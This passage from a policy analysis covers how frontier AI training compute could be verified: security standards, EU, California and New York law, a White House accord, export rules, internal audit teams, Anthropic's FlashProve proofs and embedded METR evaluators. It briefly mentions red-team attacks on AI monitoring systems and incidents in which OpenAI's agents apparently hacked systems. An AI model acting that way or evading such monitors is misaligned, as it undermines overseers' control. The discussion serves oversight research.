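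The lowest security levels include device tracking and access logs, so advocates do not have to wait for level 5. They could ask for an outside check of those records now, and for attestation when suitable chips are available.

### The auditor as a security risk

An audit creates a security risk because the auditor could leak what they see. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. An auditor without that clearance would need a continuous escort from the company under audit, and could not bring a camera or wireless device. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, so even a small audit team would add noticeably to the risk.

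RAND has since extended its security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights, which are too large to memorise, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's minds. A workload log could reveal a good deal of this knowledge, because a competitor could see which experiments a company repeated on a larger scale and might infer which idea worked.

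Some level 5 controls would also interfere with the auditor's instruments. The draft requires chips in an enclave to encrypt everything they send one another. A network tap would therefore record only encrypted data, which a re-run would not normally reproduce unless the auditor also had the keys and the other encryption settings. Shielding and power conditioning stop outsiders from learning about the work through radio signals or power lines, so a current probe like the one Kimpson used would have to sit inside the protected area. The draft also suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, but a tap at the boundary would then miss much of what the model wrote. Companies would have to design the building to include the auditor's instruments, because adding them later would breach its protections.

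### Checking without seeing

Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. Like the sealed environment in MIRI's design, these clusters would re-run the sampled work and release only a verdict. The limit on data leaving the developer's enclave largely determines where such a cluster should be. In the 70-day run example, one saved state is 12 terabytes and would take six years to send out at 63 kilobytes per second. The hashes of all 10,080 saved states, at 32 bytes each, would take about five seconds. The developer could therefore send out the hashes as its commitments, but the re-runs should take place inside the enclave unless the developer is willing to carry out drives full of weights.

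A developer with 50,000 chips would need a separate cluster of about 1,500 of the same chips to re-run 3% of its work as fast as it produces it. The developer could afford that, but the cluster would hold another copy of the weights that thieves could target. Both sides would also have to trust chips from the same few manufacturers. A smaller cluster also divides the calculations differently, which can change the rounding and make it harder to set a fair tolerance for differences in the results. Baker and colleagues still list building these clusters among the unsolved challenges.

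A data diode is hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. RAND uses diodes in its inference centre. An inward diode could bring the developer's weights into the checking facility without letting the auditor's software send anything back, but on its own it would leave the auditor with no result. An outward diode could deliver logs to the auditor without giving hackers a way in, but a dishonest program in the facility could still hide secrets in the data it carries, so the outward link also needs a tight limit on volume. RAND's centre also relies on fixed software, which suits inference much better than training, where researchers change the code constantly.

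The result itself can still leak information, but the facility can keep the leak very small by answering only yes or no. With 300 sampled segments, the auditor would receive 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, compared with 2 terabytes of weights. Almost none of the model could escape that way, but the answers to a few well-chosen questions can still reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so an auditor free to choose the questions could find out the number of parameters quite precisely. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions beforehand. The facility should also release its answers on a fixed schedule, since the time a calculation takes can give away information.

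Such short answers are difficult to dispute. If a segment fails because of a rounding error, the developer will want to show what happened, and the auditor will want to see more than a "no". The parties would need an agreed procedure for releasing further evidence, perhaps to a third person with a security clearance. If they wrote the procedure only after a failure, the developer would have a reason to limit what it releases.

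### Does any standard require it?

Neither the level 5 draft nor RAND's overview of the five levels includes a measure that requires a company to let outsiders check its claims about compute. The draft is a partial list of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it significantly.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, analyses threats to the computing environment and describes the security framework for the whole data centre as an "ongoing effort". The European standards body ETSI has published requirements that include secure boot and auditing, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. These requirements could produce useful records, but auditing a platform's security is different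 from confirming how much training took place on it. IFP also treats security and verification separately, with one recommendation on guidelines for protecting weights and others on international capacity for verification.

The three company safety frameworks in the previous section do not require developers to have their compute verified, either in their security sections or elsewhere. Compute verification as a security control is therefore still a proposal.

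Changing that in the level 5 standard would take little new text. The draft already requires chips in an enclave to be able to prove their identity and configuration to "remote parties". A revision could name an independent auditor as one of those parties, give the auditor the attestation log, and extend both requirements to the chips that run experiments outside the enclaves. The auditor would then have a list of chips and a record of authorised software that did not depend entirely on the company's word. To find out what the chips had done, the auditor would still need the workload log and sampled re-computation.

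## Adoption through law and agreement with government

A law still binds a developer that changes its mind, unlike a safety framework or a security standard. By December 2026, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all used training compute to determine which models they covered. Under all three laws, developers calculate the training compute themselves, and no outsider routinely checks the figure.

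| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Timing | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Does the developer report its compute? | Yes, to the Commission | No | No |
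| Does anyone verify it? | The Commission could, but need not | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### What the EU AI Act makes a developer do

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument.

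The developer in the 70-day example has reserved 50,000 chips and knows well before the start that its run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP will pass the 10^25 threshold, so its two weeks to give notice begin before the run reaches that point. If they began only when the run passed the threshold, on its sixth day, the notice could arrive on day 20, with more than a quarter of the training finished. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider should estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests a similar moment, when the developer commits resources to pre-training. It also calls for more clarity on how certain a provider must be before the duty applies.

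The people who plan a company's training runs have to estimate how many FLOP each run will use, and someone who knows the law has to see the estimate before the run starts. Engineers then have to keep a running total, because later training or synthetic data can push a smaller model over the threshold. They also need a written rule on what to count. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameter updates, and allow exclusions only under clear criteria.

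The Act also requires technical documentation, which includes the compute used for training and the training time. The company must keep this documentation up to date. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can require the company to provide it, but the public has no right to see it.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns these duties into a procedure. One chapter contains a form with fields for the amount of training compute and the method of measuring it. The chapter on safety and security commits signatories to write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the AI Office. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

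The Commission's guidelines allow the figure on the form to be an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This margin is tolerable for a first filter, since the largest models exceed the threshold many times over, but a cap on compute would need a much smaller one.

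### How the Commission could check the figure

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €900 million.

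The AI Office used these powers within weeks. It sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. None of these accounts lists training compute as a subject of the requests.

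The Commission has also begun to talk about stronger measures. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office could start a compute check with a request for information, asking for the figures behind the total and evidence of the utilisation, and then calculate the total both ways. A company that supplied incorrect or misleading answers would risk a fine. This is close to the liability Dean and Larsen want for compute disclosures, and it needs no new law.

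The Commission would find it harder to go beyond the company's own answers. When documents are not enough to assess compliance, the Act lets it evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes, through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. An expert with that access could confirm the number of parameters. Sampled re-computation also needs the saved states, the training data and suitable chips, and the Act does not mention access to data centres or workload logs. The Commission would probably have to argue that such access falls under "technical means".

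The power to request information about a model is also directed at the model's provider, but the cloud company often holds the best independent records. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information. They list verification among the matters that may need clarification, and discuss comparing the two ways of calculating compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. In the EU, then, reporting compute is a legal duty, and the Commission could try to verify it using powers it already has.

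### How state law can make a voluntary clause enforceable

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They don't have to state in either document how much compute they used to train the model.

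The developer therefore decides for itself whether the law covers a model. If it understated the tokens and the utilisation of the example run by a fifth each, both calculations would give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold. The model would appear to need no report, and the state would have no declared figure to question.

SB 53 is more useful for compute verification because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. For example, a developer's framework might contain this clause: "An independent auditor will confirm the training compute of every new frontier model within 60 days of the end of training." The law does not require the clause, but a developer that published it and then missed the deadline would break the law, and California's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. Falsely announcing that the audit took place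 would be a further violation, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

This works only if the clause is precise. "We intend to seek outside review of our compute where appropriate" specifies no date, auditor or result, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company had breached it. Because the penalty applies only to what the company has written, its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording like this. The clause also has to be in the document that the company uses to comply with SB 53, which for Anthropic and OpenAI is not their best-known safety framework.

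A company that regrets the clause can remove it, and the state can't prevent this. But the company must publish the revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so employees, journalists and customers can see that it has withdrawn a commitment and ask why.

The $1 million penalty is tiny for a frontier developer. By You's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. A lawsuit could hurt more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand the company's internal records as evidence, including the workload log. But SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so somebody would first have to suspect a breach. The law protects certain employees who report one.

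Only the attorney general can collect the penalty under SB 53, but private plaintiffs have started to cite the law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use its AI's autonomy as an excuse.

New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department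 of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Staff who deal with these companies every week would be better able than a general prosecutor to interpret compute records, but the Act does not require companies to submit any.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent chips to frontier developers, are not on the list, so Google is the only large cloud provider to have signed.

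Each company made four commitments. It will have internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and that prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

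The Accord set no dates. Stan reports that the companies later agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force (the administration's AI task force) and that the White House published them on 3 December.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
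| Minimum company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| An "aim" to convene the board's independent committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The order is odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. The company can also keep the last promise without holding the meeting, because it only has to "aim" to hold it.

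Nothing in the Accord is legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. The task force can't enforce it either, because it has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But when it began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was only a start.

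Neither Mascellino's nor Duball's account of the commitments mentions compute. A supporter of compute verification could still argue that the first and third commitments imply some of it. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of 40 training runs, and the auditor confirms that the monitoring worked in every one. If a forty-first run took place without monitoring, the company's controls failed, but the auditor would need compute accounting to find that run.

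I doubt a company would accept that reading if it didn't want to.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the Accord lets each company decide how far its own oversight extends. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the problem is real, because a company could choose an auditor who never asks about missing runs.

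The internal standards due on 31 January are the best opportunity to cover compute. A company could require its list of training runs to account for all of its chip-hours, and the auditor would then have to test that requirement along with the other controls. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, within the limits of antitrust law, so the others could adopt the same requirement. The commitment would still be voluntary. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and the Accord itself acknowledges that its measures may eventually become law.

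### Federal proposals

The US government has required reports on compute before. An executive order of October 2023 made companies report any training run above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The developer would have had to report the example run but not its cluster, which is capable of 5 × 10^19 operations per second. The order relied on the companies' own figures. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

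Anthropic proposed a replacement in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. The government could block a dangerous deployment and impose penalties that rise with repeated violations and depend on the company's global revenue. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as this framework.

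As in the EU, compute determines which models the law covers. The published summary includes no check on the compute figure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei compares the system to aviation, where a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. A government agency could do the testing itself or license private organisations to do it.

In November Amodei went further and set out five principles for legislation. They would apply to training and internal use as well as commercial release, which makes records of compute much more important. The table takes the principles from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and adds the compute records that a regulator would need for each.

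| Principle | What the law would require | Compute records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally | A complete list of large training runs and internal models |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed organisation, and government power to block training, internal use or release | Evidence that a blocked run is not continuing on other chips |
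| Embedded evaluators | "Roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls | Access to the workload log |
| Speed limit | Measures against full recursive self-improvement, such as a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors | The model behind each research job |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Each company's division of compute, if the limit works through compute |

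According to Stanton, none of the five explicitly requires compute verification. But the second could hardly work without it. If the government ordered a company to stop a training run, the company could stop it in one data centre and restart it in another from the last saved state. A regulator that could not check the company's other chips would have to trust the company just when it had the most to gain from disobeying.

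In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills). A company that ignored one duty for a year could owe about $91 million, far more than under the state laws.

The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As with any complete pause, inspectors would mainly need to be very good at finding hidden training runs. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that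 builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

### Regulatory capture and needless regulation

Critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself at its competitors' expense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges the accusation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November principles were received coldly outside the company.

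Anthropic's thresholds answer part of the charge because they exempt small companies, but they don't protect a company that has just crossed them. If the staff, lawyers and software for compute verification cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $40 billion. The cost of re-running samples is fairer, since it grows with the amount of computing. A speed limit could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. But Anthropic is asking for penalties that grow with its own revenue and for a government that can block its own models, which would be a considerable risk for a company interested only in protecting its position.

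This argument can be applied to compute verification. If Anthropic's rules bind everyone equally, its rivals should want an outsider to confirm that Anthropic obeys them too. A law that relied on self-reported compute would favour the companies most willing to misreport it.

Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, but he gives some support to the objection that regulation is needless, or at least premature. The June essay explains that Anthropic did not push for stronger rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

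The objection still applies to some versions of compute verification. If a law uses 10^25 FLOP only to decide which companies it covers, auditing a company's exact compute figure would achieve very little, because a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is covered even if the figure is wrong by half. The audit becomes worthwhile when a duty depends on the figure, as with a cap on research compute, a waiting period or an order to stop training. A legislature could reasonably require companies to keep the records now, which costs much less than an audit, and require the audit together with the first rule that depends on it.

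Congress is unlikely to pass any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans might cooperate on safety after seeing the consequences of inaction.

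### A rule that depends on who uses the chips

A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already makes a company's legal duties depend on who uses its computing power. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

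Earlier controls focused on where the chips went, so Chinese developers could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips rented abroad.

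To tell whether it needs a licence, a data-centre operator has to find out who owns each account, which may mean tracing a subsidiary in Singapore to a parent company in Beijing. It then has to add up the computing power it supplies to all the accounts with the same owner. Its billing system already records most of this usage, because customers pay for chips by the hour. The operator does not need to see a customer's code, data or models.

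If a cloud provider can total a Chinese customer's chip-hours for the export-control agency, it could do the same for an auditor checking Anthropic or OpenAI. The rule concerns Chinese companies, so it does not require this, but it weakens the argument that such a duty would be unworkable for the cloud industry.

The records would show only who used the chips and how much. A bill for 84 million chip-hours looks the same whether the customer trained one large model, ran thousands of experiments or answered questions from the public. The figures also come from the operator, which has a motive not to look too closely at who owns an account if it wants to keep a valuable customer. A customer can also split its work among several operators unless the agency pools their records.

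## Internal verification teams and embedded evaluators

However compute verification becomes binding, a developer's own staff must organize its records before outsiders can check them. No frontier developer is publicly known to have a team dedicated to this work. Anthropic has come closest, with a tool that proves which model produced an answer and outside evaluators who work in its offices.

### The work before an audit

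An internal verification team's first job is to reconcile the company's own lists of chips. Finance knows which chips the company has paid for, and the infrastructure team knows which chips its software can assign work to. Suppose finance has paid for 100,000 chips, the scheduling software lists 98,700, and repair records explain 900 of the 1,300 missing. The other 400 could have done 288,000 chip-hours of work in 30 days. They may be in boxes or waiting for network cables, but someone has to find them because an auditor will ask where they are.

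Somebody then has to define the workload classes in enough detail that two people would sort a job the same way. A company can test this by having two reviewers separately classify the same 200 jobs. If they disagree on 20, the definitions need more work before anyone publishes a percentage based on them. The company should also settle the definitions before it sees the totals, or it will be tempted to choose definitions that make it look good.

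Preserving evidence mostly means stopping people from deleting it. Engineers delete old saved states to free up storage, and saving a state every ten minutes during the 70-day run described earlier takes about 120 petabytes. If the auditor asks for a segment that an engineer deleted last month, the check fails even though the developer did nothing dishonest. Someone needs the authority to block deletions until the audit ends, and the budget to pay for the storage. The company also has to keep the old software versions, since a re-run on updated software may give slightly different numbers.

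The company can test its checking tools by planting false entries in a copy of its log. If the tools catch 45 out of 50, an auditor can use that 90% detection rate in the sampling calculation. If 1% of entries are false, checking 300 randomly chosen entries would then have a 93% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% for perfect tools. Outsiders should repeat the test, because the people who build a system tend to overlook its gaps. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises on systems that monitor AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

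During an audit, the developer's staff have to fetch records, escort visitors and explain mismatches. They also have to report breaches, such as a research group running a job without logging it. These reports should go to someone who does not manage research, by a fixed deadline. Otherwise, the manager who wanted the job's result can decide whether the missing log entry matters.

Existing groups already hold most of the data.

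| Group | What it holds | Why it can't do the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Job logs, chip status, power and network data | It would be checking its own logs |
| Finance | Purchases, leases and cloud bills | A bill doesn't show what a job did |
| Security | Device lists, access logs, attestation records | Its main task is to keep outsiders out |
| Safety | Model tests, transcripts, risk assessments | It knows the models better than the chips |
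| Policy and legal | Commitments, legal duties, contacts with regulators | It depends on others to interpret the logs |

A dedicated team would compare these records. Neither finance nor infrastructure staff have a particular reason to check the bill against the job log, so a mismatch can go unnoticed for months.

The engineers who build the verification tools probably belong in infrastructure, because they have to change the scheduling software. The person who signs the results should not report to the head of infrastructure or of research. Companies already use a similar arrangement for financial internal audit, in which employees check their own company's accounts and controls. The head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of the board, which approves that person's appointment and dismissal. A head of compute verification with the same protection could tell the board that a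 compute log was incomplete without first persuading the executive responsible for it.

### Who does this work now

Job advertisements show how new this work is. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists three organisations that were hiring people in May to build prototype verification systems: Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND, none of which trains frontier models. Six companies promised under the White House Accord to set up internal teams by 31 December, but those teams are supposed to monitor the safety of models, and a company could set one up without giving it access to compute records.

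Several groups at Anthropic do related work. Staff compiled the compute-allocation figures that the company published in September. An "AI R&D Intel team" tracks how capable the company's models are at AI research, and METR (2026) interviewed a member of that team when testing Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic has also worked on servers whose software another computer can check. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design, developed with the security firm Pattern Labs, in which model weights stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted program called a loader. As the loader's server starts up, a security chip measures each stage and produces a hash. A separate computer, the keyserver, checks the hash and releases the decryption key only if the server is running approved code. The loader accepts only programs with a signature showing that several engineers have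 reviewed them.

Anthropic's design is meant to protect weights and customers' data. Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own keyservers. An auditor with a keyserver would have a list of every server that requested the key to a particular model, and the developer could not edit that list. Anthropic calls the work an early sketch, and the design covers only inference, so the auditor would learn nothing from it about training.

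### Proving which model gave an answer

By May 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. On 2 November it released one, called FlashProve. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

FlashProve proves only that a model with a particular set of weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The person checking the proof learns nothing about the weights. At present, a customer can't tell whether a routing service has switched to a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can't tell whether the model it tested is the one the public gets.

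*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a method with two phases. First, the developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. Later, for each request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed model generated the output tokens. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. It is based on an interactive test in which a checker asks random questions about a long calculation, and a cheating prover would almost certainly get some of them wrong. A hash function can replace the checker by generating the questions from what the prover has already committed to, so the prover can't pick easy ones.

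Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. The system also proves many requests together after the answers exist, and loads the weights one piece at a time, so a single H100 is enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq report these measurements:

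| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

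FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works in batches. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

Proving every answer is still far too expensive, because a developer would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. But it could afford to prove a sample. One H100 could prove 300 answers of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and an ordinary processor could check the proofs in about an hour and a half. If 1% of the answers in the log came from a different model than the one recorded, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer the developer couldn't prove. The developer would have to commit to the log before the auditor chose the sample.

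Re-running the same 300 answers would take far less computing, but whoever did it would need the weights. FlashProve is therefore most useful where the developer won't allow the weights on an auditor's equipment. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an auditor could ask for proofs that answers logged under an older model came from that model. However, the proofs are so large that sending 300 of them out of the building at the 63 kilobytes per second discussed under security standards would take about a day, so the auditor might prefer to run the checking program inside and take away only the result.

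Anthropic suggests that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with pacing rules, and Razzaq's list of uses includes letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. Proofs of individual answers would not be enough for that, because a chip could produce provable answers for half the day and train a model for the other half. The regulator would also have to do compute accounting, comparing the number of proven tokens with the number the chip could have produced.

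The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context per request, too few for almost any serious work by an AI agent. The test ran a version of Llama compressed to four bits per weight, while the ordinary inference used for comparison had eight.

The team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, partly because Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, helped build the system. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. The program that produces the proofs has no formal checks. A bug there could leak information about the weights or make honest proofs fail, but it should not make the Lean verifier accept a false claim, because the verifier's guarantee also covers dishonest provers.

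FlashProve also does not show how much compute trained the model. At the May workshop, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending such proofs to training compute in future work. If the overhead were similar, proving the whole 70-day run would take 70 times the original compute and occupy the same cluster for more than 13 years. Proving only the 300 sampled segments would still occupy it for about 146 days.

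### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Someone outside the company still needs to use tools like this. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators station inside banks.

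Days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the company's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

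Anthropic began acting on the commitment in October. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's in-house risk assessors.

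METR had much less to work with a few weeks earlier for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It could also query the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may disclose that Anthropic used this right and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed information.

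METR's first reports under this access show that it could publish its conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from its assessment of research acceleration, published the same day. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

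Compute records would be at particular risk of redaction, because Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. But Anthropic also says it has evaluators so that they can examine what the public can't and publish a reasoned conclusion. METR's published work from inside Anthropic has dealt with research acceleration and misalignment. METR has not published a check of the company's chips against its workloads.

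Six people could do part of that job. Checking a random sample of 30 projects every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, would take 15 working days if each project took half a day. That is a quarter of the team's time, not counting inspecting the chip inventory or re-running jobs. The team also needs the right expertise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need skills suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. An expert in testing models for dangerous knowledge may never have read a computing cluster's logs.

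An evaluator with this much access must also protect what it learns. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and keeps the most restricted level even from other staff. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

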